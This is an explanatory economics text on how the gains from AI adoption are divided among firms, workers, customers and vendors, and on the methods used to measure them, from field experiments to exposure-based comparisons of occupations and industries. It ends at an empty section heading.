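# Measuring which firms and workers gain from AI

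## What it means to gain from AI and why gains move

When a business starts using artificial intelligence (AI), the benefit need not stay with that business. It may go to customers through lower prices, to staff through higher pay, or to the company that sells the AI through revenue, and some of it may reach people who have never used the technology. So far, economists disagree a good deal about how large these benefits are and who gets them, partly because the evidence is new and partly because they often mean different things by "the gains from AI".

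A *gain* here is how much better off a firm, worker or customer is than they would have been without AI. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without AI, called the *counterfactual*, so they estimate it, for instance from similar firms that did not adopt AI or from a model. Comparing outcomes before and after AI is not enough, because a firm whose profits rose 5% is worse off if they would have risen 8% without AI.

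An example with invented numbers illustrates the other basic terms. An accounting firm charges each client $1,000 for a year's accounts. It pays $600 of that to its accountants and $300 to other firms for rent, supplies and so on, and keeps $100 as profit. Its *value added*, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms, is $700 per client, all of which goes to wages and profit. A client who would have paid up to $1,300 gets $300 of *consumer surplus*, which is what a product is worth to its buyer beyond the price.

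Now the firm buys AI software that does part of the bookkeeping. The software costs $20 per client, which just covers the vendor's costs, and saves accountants' time worth $120, so serving a client costs $100 less. A time saving of a fifth is a bit generous but plausible. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found that accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. That is about 15% less time per client if their hours stayed the same. The example also assumes that the accountants find equally well-paid work for the hours they save. If they can't, part of the $100 is just income they have lost.

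### Following the $100

If no other firm has the software, rivals' costs do not change and the going fee stays at $1,000. The firm keeps the whole $100 saving, so its profit per client doubles to $200.

Then the rivals buy the same software. They can now undercut a $1,000 fee and still make money, and in a competitive market they keep doing so until the fee is $900 and profit is back to the usual $100, which leaves the clients with the whole gain. Warren Buffett saw this happen to the textile mills that his company, Berkshire Hathaway, used to own. In a 1985 letter quoted by GuruFocus, he wrote that once enough mills had bought new machinery, "their reduced costs became the baseline for reduced prices industry wide".

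Next, the vendor raises its price from $20 to $110 per client. No firm can afford to go back to manual bookkeeping while the fee is $900, since its costs would be $900 too. All the firms pay, their costs rise by $90, and the fee follows to $990. The vendor has $90 of the gain and the client has $10. (The vendor could go as high as $120. Beyond that, firms would do better without the software.)

In the final case, the vendor's price is back at $20, but few accountants can reliably catch the software's mistakes. Firms compete to hire them, raising their pay per client from $480 to $550, or about 15% more per hour. The fee settles at $970, so the accountants gain $70 and the client gains $30.

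| Situation | Fee | Firm's AI bill | Client's gain | Firm's gain | Vendor's gain | Accountants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only this firm has AI | $1,000 | $20 | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| All rivals have AI | $900 | $20 | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor raises its price | $990 | $110 | $10 | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| Scarce accountants bargain | $970 | $20 | $30 | $0 | $0 | $70 |

The software does the same work in every row, but the *incidence* of the gain changes. Incidence means who finally receives the gain, as opposed to where it first appears. Economists took the word from the study of taxes. If a government taxes butter sellers and the shop price rises by 80% of the tax, buyers bear 80% of it, regardless of who sends the money to the treasury. In the accounting example, incidence depends mostly on who has alternatives. Clients do well when they can choose among several cheap firms,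 and the vendor does well when firms have no other software to switch to.

In real bargains, it is hard to tell how much of a price cut comes from AI. KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, has bargained over AI savings as a client. According to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026), KPMG International told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to hand on its savings from AI and threatened to hire another firm. The fee fell by 14%, from $416,000 for the 2024 audit to $357,000 for 2025. The 14% does not measure the *pass-through* of AI savings (the share of a cost saving that a seller hands on to buyers as a lower price), because KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton now knew them well. KPMG may also be an unusually well-informed client, and average audit fees rose in every European country but one in the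 year before a November 2025 survey.

Vendors have also tried to raise prices. Microsoft (2025) announced new AI features and higher prices for its office software together. *Microsoft to increase Office suite prices across the board starting July 2026* (Foley, 2025) reported that the list price of one business plan would rise from $36 to $39 per user per month. Company officials attributed the increase to AI features and to security and management tools. We can't tell from the price whether the features are worth more or less than the extra $3 to a customer. Large customers are also pushing back, and *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* (Palazzolo) described many of them renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers.

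### Effects on everyone else

A *spillover* is an effect of one party's AI use on others. A *price spillover* (textbooks call it a pecuniary externality) works through prices or wages. Suppose the only firm with the software cuts its fee by $50, to $950, to win clients, and its rivals have to match it. Each rival loses $50 per client, and each of its clients gains $50. The two amounts cancel across the economy, but the rivals' owners lose money even though they never bought any AI.

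The AI boom has already produced price spillovers of this sort. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that spending on data centers had pushed up the price of memory chips. Chip makers gain, and other buyers of memory pay more. Workers can lose too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a tool that makes clients more productive can cut the income of the people who used to sell them the same work.

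Besides transferring money between buyers and sellers, a price cut can create gains that are no one else's loss. Someone who values a set of accounts at $950 will not buy it for $1,000, but will buy it for $900 and be $50 better off.

An *unpaid spillover* is an effect on other people that involves no payment or price change. For example, one of the firm's accountants might post a checklist online for catching the software's errors, which a bookkeeper in another town uses to save $10 per client. That $10 adds to the original $100 gain, whereas a fee cut only transfers part of the $100 to the client. Unpaid spillovers can also do harm, as when the software produces wrong figures and a tax office spends days correcting them. A firm deciding whether to buy AI has little reason to count either the benefits or the harms to others. An economist measuring the total gain has to count both, but must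 not add a client's $100 fee cut to the firm's $100 cost saving and report a gain of $200.

The effects extend beyond the accounting market. Many of the clients are businesses, so a bakery that pays $100 less for its accounts may sell cheaper bread if competing bakeries save too. Accountants with time to spare look for other work and may push down pay there. A *general equilibrium* analysis lets all prices, wages and quantities adjust to one another. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) contains a small one, in which the price of AI and the wages of three groups of workers move together. One group does work that AI can replace, another does work that complements AI, and a third makes final goods in jobs that AI adoption does not directly affect. As AI improves, the third group's wage rises in step with GDP, so these workers gain from AI without building or using it. This result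 follows from the model's assumptions, and real wages may not follow the same pattern.

### Why AI bills, AI use and profits can mislead

Between the second and third rows of the table, the firm's AI bill rises more than fivefold while the client's gain drops from $100 to $10. Someone who saw only the bill might conclude that AI had become much more useful.

Firms also have good reason to pay for AI that leaves them no better off than before it existed. With the fee at $900, a firm without the software makes no profit, and a firm with it makes $100 per client. The firm with AI therefore gains $100 per client compared with being the only one without it, but nothing compared with a world in which nobody has it. Both counterfactuals are sensible, so an estimate of the gain means little unless we know which one it uses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this formally. Each firm expects to win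 market share by automating more than its rivals, but all of them automate and the gains in share cancel. Customers can still benefit in that model because prices fall.

Actual AI bills are rising for reasons that fit several of these stories. Daly (2026), in *Why AI Spending Is Soaring*, attributed the rise to vendors switching from fixed licenses to charging by use, usually per token (a fragment of text). Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI agents could raise token consumption 24-fold by 2030, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the cost to AI firms of running a very large model would fall by nearly 90% between 2025 and 2030. If both forecasts held and vendors passed on all the savings, customers would pay about a tenth as much per token but use 24 times as many, so their bills would be about 2.4 times as large. They might be getting far more for their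 money, or just keeping up with competitors.

Counts of AI users have the same weakness, since every firm uses AI in the last three rows but the main beneficiary differs each time. The counts also depend on the question asked. In October 2025 about 10% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods and services. The Bureau then began asking about use in "any" business function, and by late April 2026 the figure was 19.8%. Some of the increase came from growth in use and some from the new question. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argued that partial answers about which firms and workers use AI, and for what, are not good enough for policymakers. Firms counted as users can also be using AI only slightly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found adoption "widespread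 but shallow".

Profits may not show the gain, even though they look like a more direct measure. In the second row, the firm's profit is the same as before AI, while its sales have fallen by 10% and its value added has fallen from $700 to $580 per client. The accountants' freed time produces the missing $120 at another firm, so total value added in dollars is unchanged. The entire gain is in the lower fee, and statisticians will detect it only if they measure the price of accounting correctly.

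Firms' profits can fall even when the total gain from AI is large. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modeled one AI provider that sells to two competing firms, which adapt its model with their own data and sell the result to consumers. When computing gets cheaper, the provider and the consumers always gain. The two firms can lose, but only if computing was expensive to begin with. They lose because they spend more on preparing data as they compete on quality, and because the provider charges more for the additional use their better products attract.

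Timing also affects measured gains. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) scored large US companies' AI adoption from their annual filings for 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, companies that were piloting AI had profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower than those with little or no AI, while those that had built it deeply into their operations had margins 12.6 points higher than the same group. Adopters pay for data, integration and reorganization before they see savings, and most record AI spending as an operating expense, which reduces profit immediately. These correlations are fragile. The dip at the pilot stage is no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compare companies within the same sector and year, and only 19 non-technology companies had reached the deepest level of adoption.

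Conventional measures may miss some benefits to consumers, such as better search results and navigation (*AI and the Economy*, 2026). The US national accounts also have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) noted in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Share prices move sooner than official statistics because they reflect the profits that investors expect. In July 2026, Federal Reserve staff (2026) wrote that financial markets had responded strongly to AI news, while data on output and jobs showed little change.

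### Six ways of measuring

Economists who studied the second row of the table could report a $100 gain, no gain or a fall in sales, and all be right about the question they had asked. They have six main approaches:

- Experiments and studies inside firms compare work done with AI and without it, and estimate the total gain at the place where people use it.
- Comparisons by *exposure*, a score for how far AI could perform or assist the tasks of an occupation, industry or region, show who gained relative to whom.
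- Weighting each industry's cost saving by its sales as a share of GDP gives a total gain for the whole economy, whoever receives it.
- Equilibrium models of supply chains follow the saving through prices and wages to its final incidence.
- Agent-based models, which simulate many firms and households following simple rules, also address incidence, including who wins and loses while the economy is still adjusting.
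- National accounts and share prices cover recorded income: what firms and workers have actually received, and what investors expect owners to receive later.

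## Measuring the gain where AI is used

Most of these approaches need a figure for how much AI changes a piece of work, which researchers must either measure themselves or take from someone else who has. A supply-chain model can trace how a 15% cost saving affects prices and wages, but it can't establish that AI saves 15%. The argument for starting where people use AI is that researchers can show cause and effect only there, because a firm can give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results.

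Comparing users with non-users is not enough, since the two groups may differ for other reasons. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where the programmers who adopted AI early had been submitting far more code than their colleagues before they had it. A simple comparison therefore mixes two things:

users' results − non-users' results = gain from AI + gap that would have existed without AI

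Randomly assigning who gets AI removes the gap, because it makes the two groups alike on average in talent, ambition and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In a large experiment, the control group's average is then a good estimate of how the group with AI would have done without it.

### Shoppers and support agents

Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large cross-border online retailer tested generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in seven parts of its business. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, analyzed the experiments. (One of them works for the retailer, and two were consultants to it.) In five of the seven they had detailed sales data:

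| What the AI did | What the control group got | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A notice that no help was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, if any | +2.1% |
| Wrote marketing messages | About 2,000 standard messages | +1.6%, not significant |
| Rewrote the titles of Google ads | The original titles | −4.5%, not significant |

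Much of the variation comes from what the AI is compared with, shown in the middle column. The chatbot's 16.3% gain is relative to no help at all. In another test, shoppers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5% more than those who had only human agents, though this result is statistically weaker. AI descriptions raised sales by 6.1% for products that previously had fewer than 50 words of text and had no detectable effect on the rest.

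Because prices, staff and equipment were the same in both groups, Fang and colleagues count a 2.9% rise in sales as a 2.9% rise in *total factor productivity*, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Shoppers became more likely to buy something, but buyers did not spend more per order. They also didn't return more goods, which suggests that the AI was not leading shoppers to make bad purchases.

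To get a yearly figure, Fang and colleagues multiplied each gain per shopper by the number of times the experiment would fit into a year. Better search added 6.5 cents in nine days, or $2.63 a year. The chatbot added 27 cents in two months, or $1.64 a year. With the two smaller effects, the total is about $5 per consumer. This is probably an overestimate, since it assumes that a typical consumer asks for help before buying every two months and that the effects can be added together. The $5 is also sales revenue, much of which has to pay for the goods.

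The best-known study of workers, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained about 30%, and Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, recounted that agents with AI and two months' experience did about as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The employer did not assign the assistant at random, so the estimate relies on agents who got it early and late having similar performance trends beforehand.

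An average gain can also hide losses. A field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), split agents into five groups. In three of them, AI clearly shortened response times, by 6% to 13%. In another, agents took about 9% longer to respond, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points.

### Small sellers with a platform's AI

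Resolving more support tickets or improving a product page does not necessarily make a firm grow. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at growth directly in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*. In 2024 a leading Chinese e-commerce platform built generative AI into the software that sellers use to run their stores. The AI writes listings, edits product images, suggests products to stock and helps with customer service. After a free month, sellers pay 99 yuan (about $14) a month.

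The platform's records show which sellers used the AI and what they sold. Barwick and colleagues matched adopters with similar non-adopters and compared how each group's sales changed, a method called *difference-in-differences*. If adopters' sales grew 60% and non-adopters' grew 10%, the estimated effect of AI would be roughly 50 percentage points. Among firms with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders.

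The smallest firms gained most in proportion to their size. This was not obvious in advance, because a shared tool gives small firms something that large ones already have, but well-run firms may get more out of it. Barwick and colleagues cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which an AI business assistant helped high-performing entrepreneurs and hurt low-performing ones. On the Chinese platform, gains were largest for sellers whose costs had been high relative to sales, and in markets where demand is hard to predict.

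The 51.6% gain is much larger than the 2% or 3% that the retail experiments found for search and descriptions. One reason is that the sellers got a bundle of tools, and small firms start from a low base. Another might be that sellers sign up for AI when they are about to put more effort into the business. Matching sellers on their past can't rule this out. Barwick and colleagues also used instrumental variables, which isolate differences in adoption that should be unrelated to anything else that affects sales, and got similar results. This strengthens the evidence, but randomly assigning the tools would be more convincing.

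A firm's age may matter as well as its size. *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses. The $47,000 was for the first year, and firms eight or more years old saw no gain.

### From more code to more software

Programmers have some of the most capable AI tools, and their work leaves a record at every stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 programmers. It matches each one who adopted AI with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately.

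Programmers who had adopted every generation of AI tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases. Eastwood explained in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases includes only tools that work alongside a programmer, because fully autonomous agents can't release software themselves.

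Part of the drop may reflect a flaw in using lines of code as a measure, since AI can write long programs where short ones would do. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what to release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how readily one input can replace another, and a value below one means the inputs are complements.

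A simplified version of their model shows how strong a limit 0.25 implies. Give code and human review equal weight and set both to 1 at the start:

software released = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If review stays at 1, releases rise by 24% when code rises to 2.8, and by only 26% even when code rises without limit. To increase releases further, the firm needs more reviewing, or AI that can do the reviewing.

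The gain may shrink again before it reaches customers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise in any of the four. People may still be finding apps that suit them better, but this is less likely because a growing share of new apps attract almost no users.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per programmer. By April 2026, the number had risen from 21 to 44 a month. The researchers link an increase of about 1.5 times to programmers' own AI use. The rest of the increase occurred among all programmers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell how much of it came from AI.

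The extra code had drawbacks that were not included in the target. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many requests, and the share of requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Spending on AI per request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $20, which is still little compared with the cost of a programmer's time. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but defects may take longer to appear.

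### What executives report

An easier method is to ask firms what they have gained. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. US employees in a parallel survey expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

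The reports of no effect are plausible, given how lightly most firms use AI. But executives, like researchers, can't observe what would have happened without AI. Even with detailed usage logs and 28 months of data, the software company's researchers could not say whether AI had multiplied output by 1.5 or by 2.1. An executive without a comparison group could easily miss a gain of 1% or 2% amid ordinary changes in demand, or credit AI with the results of a reorganization in the same year.

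Users also misjudge their own gains. In a randomized trial by the AI evaluation group METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but the trial still shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

The measured gain also depends on how productivity is defined. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. In the earlier accounting example, AI saves a fifth of the accountants' time, so each can serve 25% more clients. But competition cuts the fee by 10%, so sales per accountant rise by only 12.5%. An executive who correctly reported that rise would leave out half of the improvement, which went to clients through lower fees.

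Layoffs that companies attribute to AI raise the same problem, and companies also have reasons to misstate the cause. A firm that has lost customers may tell investors that it is becoming more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. Suppose a firm would have cut 80 jobs because of weak demand, but cuts 100 after buying AI. AI accounts for 20 of those cuts, so a firm that attributes all 100 to AI overstates the effect fivefold. A count of such announcements would also omit people whom firms didn't hire because of AI, and workers who lost their jobs because a rival used AI to win their employer's customers.

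Usage logs avoid relying on executives' opinions. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used samples of about a million conversations each with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic. Anthropic's classifier matches each conversation to a task in some occupation, and its data include estimates of how long the task takes with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen then calculated, for each occupation and country:

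value of time saved = conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

The estimated gain, scaled up for Claude's share of the market, is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the GDP of the 86 countries covered. Other scaling assumptions give estimates from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. In nearly every country, use was tilted toward better-paid occupations.

The hours saved look too high next to what firms observe. For answering a customer's question, the estimate is 21 minutes without AI and 3.4 with it, a saving of more than 80%. The support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour saved about 13% of their time per issue. The tools and tasks differ, but the gap is very large. People also tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it is good at, including some they would otherwise have skipped. A student's request for help with coursework may also count as hours of a teacher's time.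 Fan and Nguyen treat the $2.7 trillion as the labor cost of the time saved, which is different from an increase in GDP because the time adds to output only if people use it productively.

### When one seller's gain is another's loss

The main objection to all of this evidence is that people who get AI may affect the people who don't, which statisticians call *interference*. If that happens, the control group no longer shows what would have happened without AI, even in a perfectly run experiment.

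In a hypothetical market, 100 sellers each get 100 orders a week. Half of them, chosen at random, are given AI. Each seller with AI gains 10 orders a week, 8 that would have gone to sellers without AI and 2 from people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

| Share of sellers with AI | Orders per seller with AI | Orders per seller without AI | Average per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 |
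| Half | 110 | 92 | 101 |
| All | 102 | – | 102 |

The experiment compares 110 orders with AI to 92 without it and finds a gain of 18 orders, or about 20%. Yet total orders have risen by only 1%. If every seller gets AI, none can take orders from sellers without it, and the total rises by 2%. The 18 orders measure how many fewer orders a seller would get without AI when half its rivals have it, but they are a poor guide to the gain for the whole market.

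Interference can also make a gain look too small. If agents with an AI assistant pass on what they learn to colleagues without one, both groups improve and the difference between them shrinks.

This problem is unlikely to affect the 15% gain much, because support agents at one firm mostly aren't competing for the same customers. In the retail experiments, shoppers who bought more from the platform may have bought less elsewhere, which the platform's data would not show. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition could offset the gains once the whole industry has AI.

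The Chinese sellers are the hardest case because adopters and non-adopters compete on the same platform, so adopters may gain sales at non-adopters' expense. Barwick and colleagues checked for this by looking at whole product categories. In categories where buyers and sellers had lacked information before the AI arrived, existing firms sold more, more firms entered and more new products appeared. The researchers conclude that AI expanded these markets rather than just moving sales from non-adopters to adopters. This is decent evidence against pure business stealing on the platform, but it does not show that the full 51.6% was new business. Some of the extra sales may have come from shops elsewhere.

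A better remedy is to randomize twice. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), with a program that helped young, educated job seekers in France. They first randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of job seekers to help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. Then they randomly chose which individuals would get help.

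The same design could be used to estimate every row of the sellers' table. Sellers without AI get 92 orders in half-treated markets and 100 in untreated ones, so comparing the two groups would show the 8 lost orders. Comparing market averages would give the total gain, which is 1% with half the sellers treated and 2% with all of them treated. In France, the job seekers who got help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but the gains did not last and came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the program had very little net benefit.

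None of the studies of shoppers, sellers or programmers described here randomized the share of a market that got AI. An e-commerce platform could randomize it by offering AI to a different share of sellers in each product category. The experiment would need many categories that don't compete for the same customers, and sellers in the untreated categories would have to avoid using the AI tools that anyone can buy for a few dollars a month.

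## Comparing workers and industries more and less exposed to AI

Nobody can randomly assign AI to half of an economy, so many labor economists use existing records to compare occupations or industries. They look at how jobs, pay and output changed after AI arrived where it could do or assist with much of the work, and compare those changes with the changes where it could do little. They argue that real outcomes matter most in the end, and that faster work on one task need not change a firm's sales or staffing. Records for a whole economy also include firms that close, firms that start up and people who change occupation, all of which an experiment inside one company misses.

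Researchers mostly compare workers and industries by their exposure to AI instead of their actual use of it, because firms choose whether to use AI and those that do may differ from the rest. Programmers who adopted it early may also differ from other programmers. An exposure score depends on the kind of work people do, and researchers can often calculate it from records that predate the technology.

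### Scoring jobs by their tasks

Most scores start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. People or a language model go through the list and judge whether AI could make each task much faster at the same quality. In the best-known scheme, by Eloundou and colleagues, a task gets 1 point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks. For a job with ten equally important tasks, of which three get 1 point, four get half a point and three get nothing:

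exposure = (3 × 1 + 4 × ½ + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.5

An industry's AI exposure score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by how many people work in each. If 40% of an industry's staff have a job that scores 0.5 and 60% have one that scores 0.1, the industry scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The score measures what AI could do, so an occupation can rank high even if hardly anyone in it uses AI. A Brookings review noted that several clerical occupations have high exposure and low use. Some researchers therefore count how many chatbot conversations concern each occupation's tasks, but those counts depend on who uses the chatbot. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) repeated one employment comparison with the same workers and controls, changing only the AI platform that supplied the scores. The estimates varied, which the paper attributes to differences in the platforms' users.

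Jobs also change while economists are studying them. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the AI exposure of each of 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline came from employers shifting their hiring toward less exposed jobs, 39% from employers changing the tasks in jobs they still advertised, and the rest from the two happening together. A study that gives every accountant the same fixed score can't detect the change in tasks, so it would treat a firm that kept its accountants but gave them quite different work as unaffected.

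### The difference-in-differences equation

With scores in hand, researchers usually apply difference-in-differences, the method that Barwick and colleagues used for online sellers. A standard version of the equation is:

y(j,t) = a(j) + d(t) + b × exposure(j) × after(t) + error(j,t)

Here y(j,t) is an outcome, such as the logarithm of employment, in occupation or industry j in year t. The constant a(j) covers lasting differences, such as there being far more nurses than actuaries. The constant d(t) covers whatever happened to everyone in a given year, such as a recession. The term after(t) is 0 before AI arrives and 1 afterwards. That leaves b, the number the researchers want. With only two groups, one with an exposure of 1 and the other with 0, it is simply:

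b = change in the exposed group − change in the unexposed group

b measures what AI did to one group relative to the other only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before AI arrived, but not whether they would have continued to without it.

### Industries with more exposed workers

In *AI, Output, and Employment*, Johnston and Makridis (2026) applied the method to records covering nearly all US employers from 2017 to 2024. They scored each industry in each state for AI exposure, based on its occupations before the pandemic. An industry's mix of occupations varies by state. The oil industry in Texas, for example, has a different balance of programmers and bid writers from the one in Oklahoma. Johnston and Makridis also replaced the single constant d(t) with one for each state in each year and one for each industry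 in each year, so neither a boom in Texas nor a national slump in oil can produce the result by itself.

Makridis and Johnston found that one standard deviation more exposure to AI raised an industry's output by 7%. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the exposure scores are. If the scores followed a bell curve, an industry one standard deviation above the average would be more exposed than about 84% of the others.) In a ProMarket article, they put the effect at roughly 10% by 2024, which is consistent with a gain that grew over time. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a person to work with it and did not change significantly where AI can do tasks alone. They also concluded that labor's share of income fell.

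Output in the more exposed industries began to pull ahead in 2021, so ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, can't explain the start of the gains. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to workplace tools that were already available, such as GitHub Copilot for programmers and Jasper for marketing. But few US businesses used AI to produce goods and services even in late 2025, so such a large early effect would require enormous gains at a small number of firms. Some of the effect may instead have a different cause. Remote work, for instance, may have helped the office-based parts of an industry in some states more than in others, and the controls would not remove that difference.

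*AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, a follow-up by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, used workers' reported AI use instead of exposure. It found that industries in states where more workers said they often used AI in 2025 and early 2026 had grown faster since 2020. The employment differences were positive but imprecise, and a measure of AI use by industry alone did not reproduce the output result. Most of the growth came before the reports of AI use, so prosperous industries may have bought more AI. Makridis and colleagues call their estimates descriptive.

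### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most discussed comparison of workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which first appeared in August 2025 and was revised in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, all at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and tracks employment by age.

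Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure comes from dividing one by the other:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. In data to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

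The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, even as the rate at which young workers left those jobs fell. It was also larger in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude, one standard deviation more automation went with about 10% lower employment growth among the youngest workers. Use that complements a person's own work had no significant relationship with the youngest workers' employment. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI contributed to the decline, since a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

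### Over-hiring and other explanations

Many exposed jobs are office jobs, and much besides AI has affected office work since 2020. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and interest rates rose sharply from March 2022. According to the Brookings review, Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and argued that interest rates fit the timing better than AI.

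Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adjusting the comparison for several of these explanations. The figures are for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018:

| What the comparison adjusts for | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
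| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points, weakly significant |
| All three | −8.0 points, not significant |

Interest rates barely matter in this table, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office jobs. The timing is stronger evidence that interest rates don't explain the gap, because it kept widening after rates stabilized and then fell.

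The timing of the decline is also evidence against over-hiring as the explanation. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. If firms had only been undoing a hiring boom, the fall should have stopped after about 13 points, roughly where it stood in November 2022, but relative employment fell about another 17 points after that. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller.

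Education is the alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the estimate, from −18 to −9. Perhaps the pandemic disrupted recent graduates' schooling, or something else hurt their job prospects. But AI may be best at the written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. They also found a gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so college graduates' troubles can't fully explain the result.

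ADP's clients may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gaps are similar for professional, information and financial services (23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey). They differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than those in less exposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may explain part of this difference. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) lists another estimate, by Tucker, of a 12.4% relative decline for workers aged 22 to 24 by mid-2025. It does not convert either Tucker's figure or the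 19% into a number of displaced workers, because the necessary data are unavailable.

The decline is probably real in white-collar businesses, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have estimated the effect of AI.

### Lost tasks and growing employers

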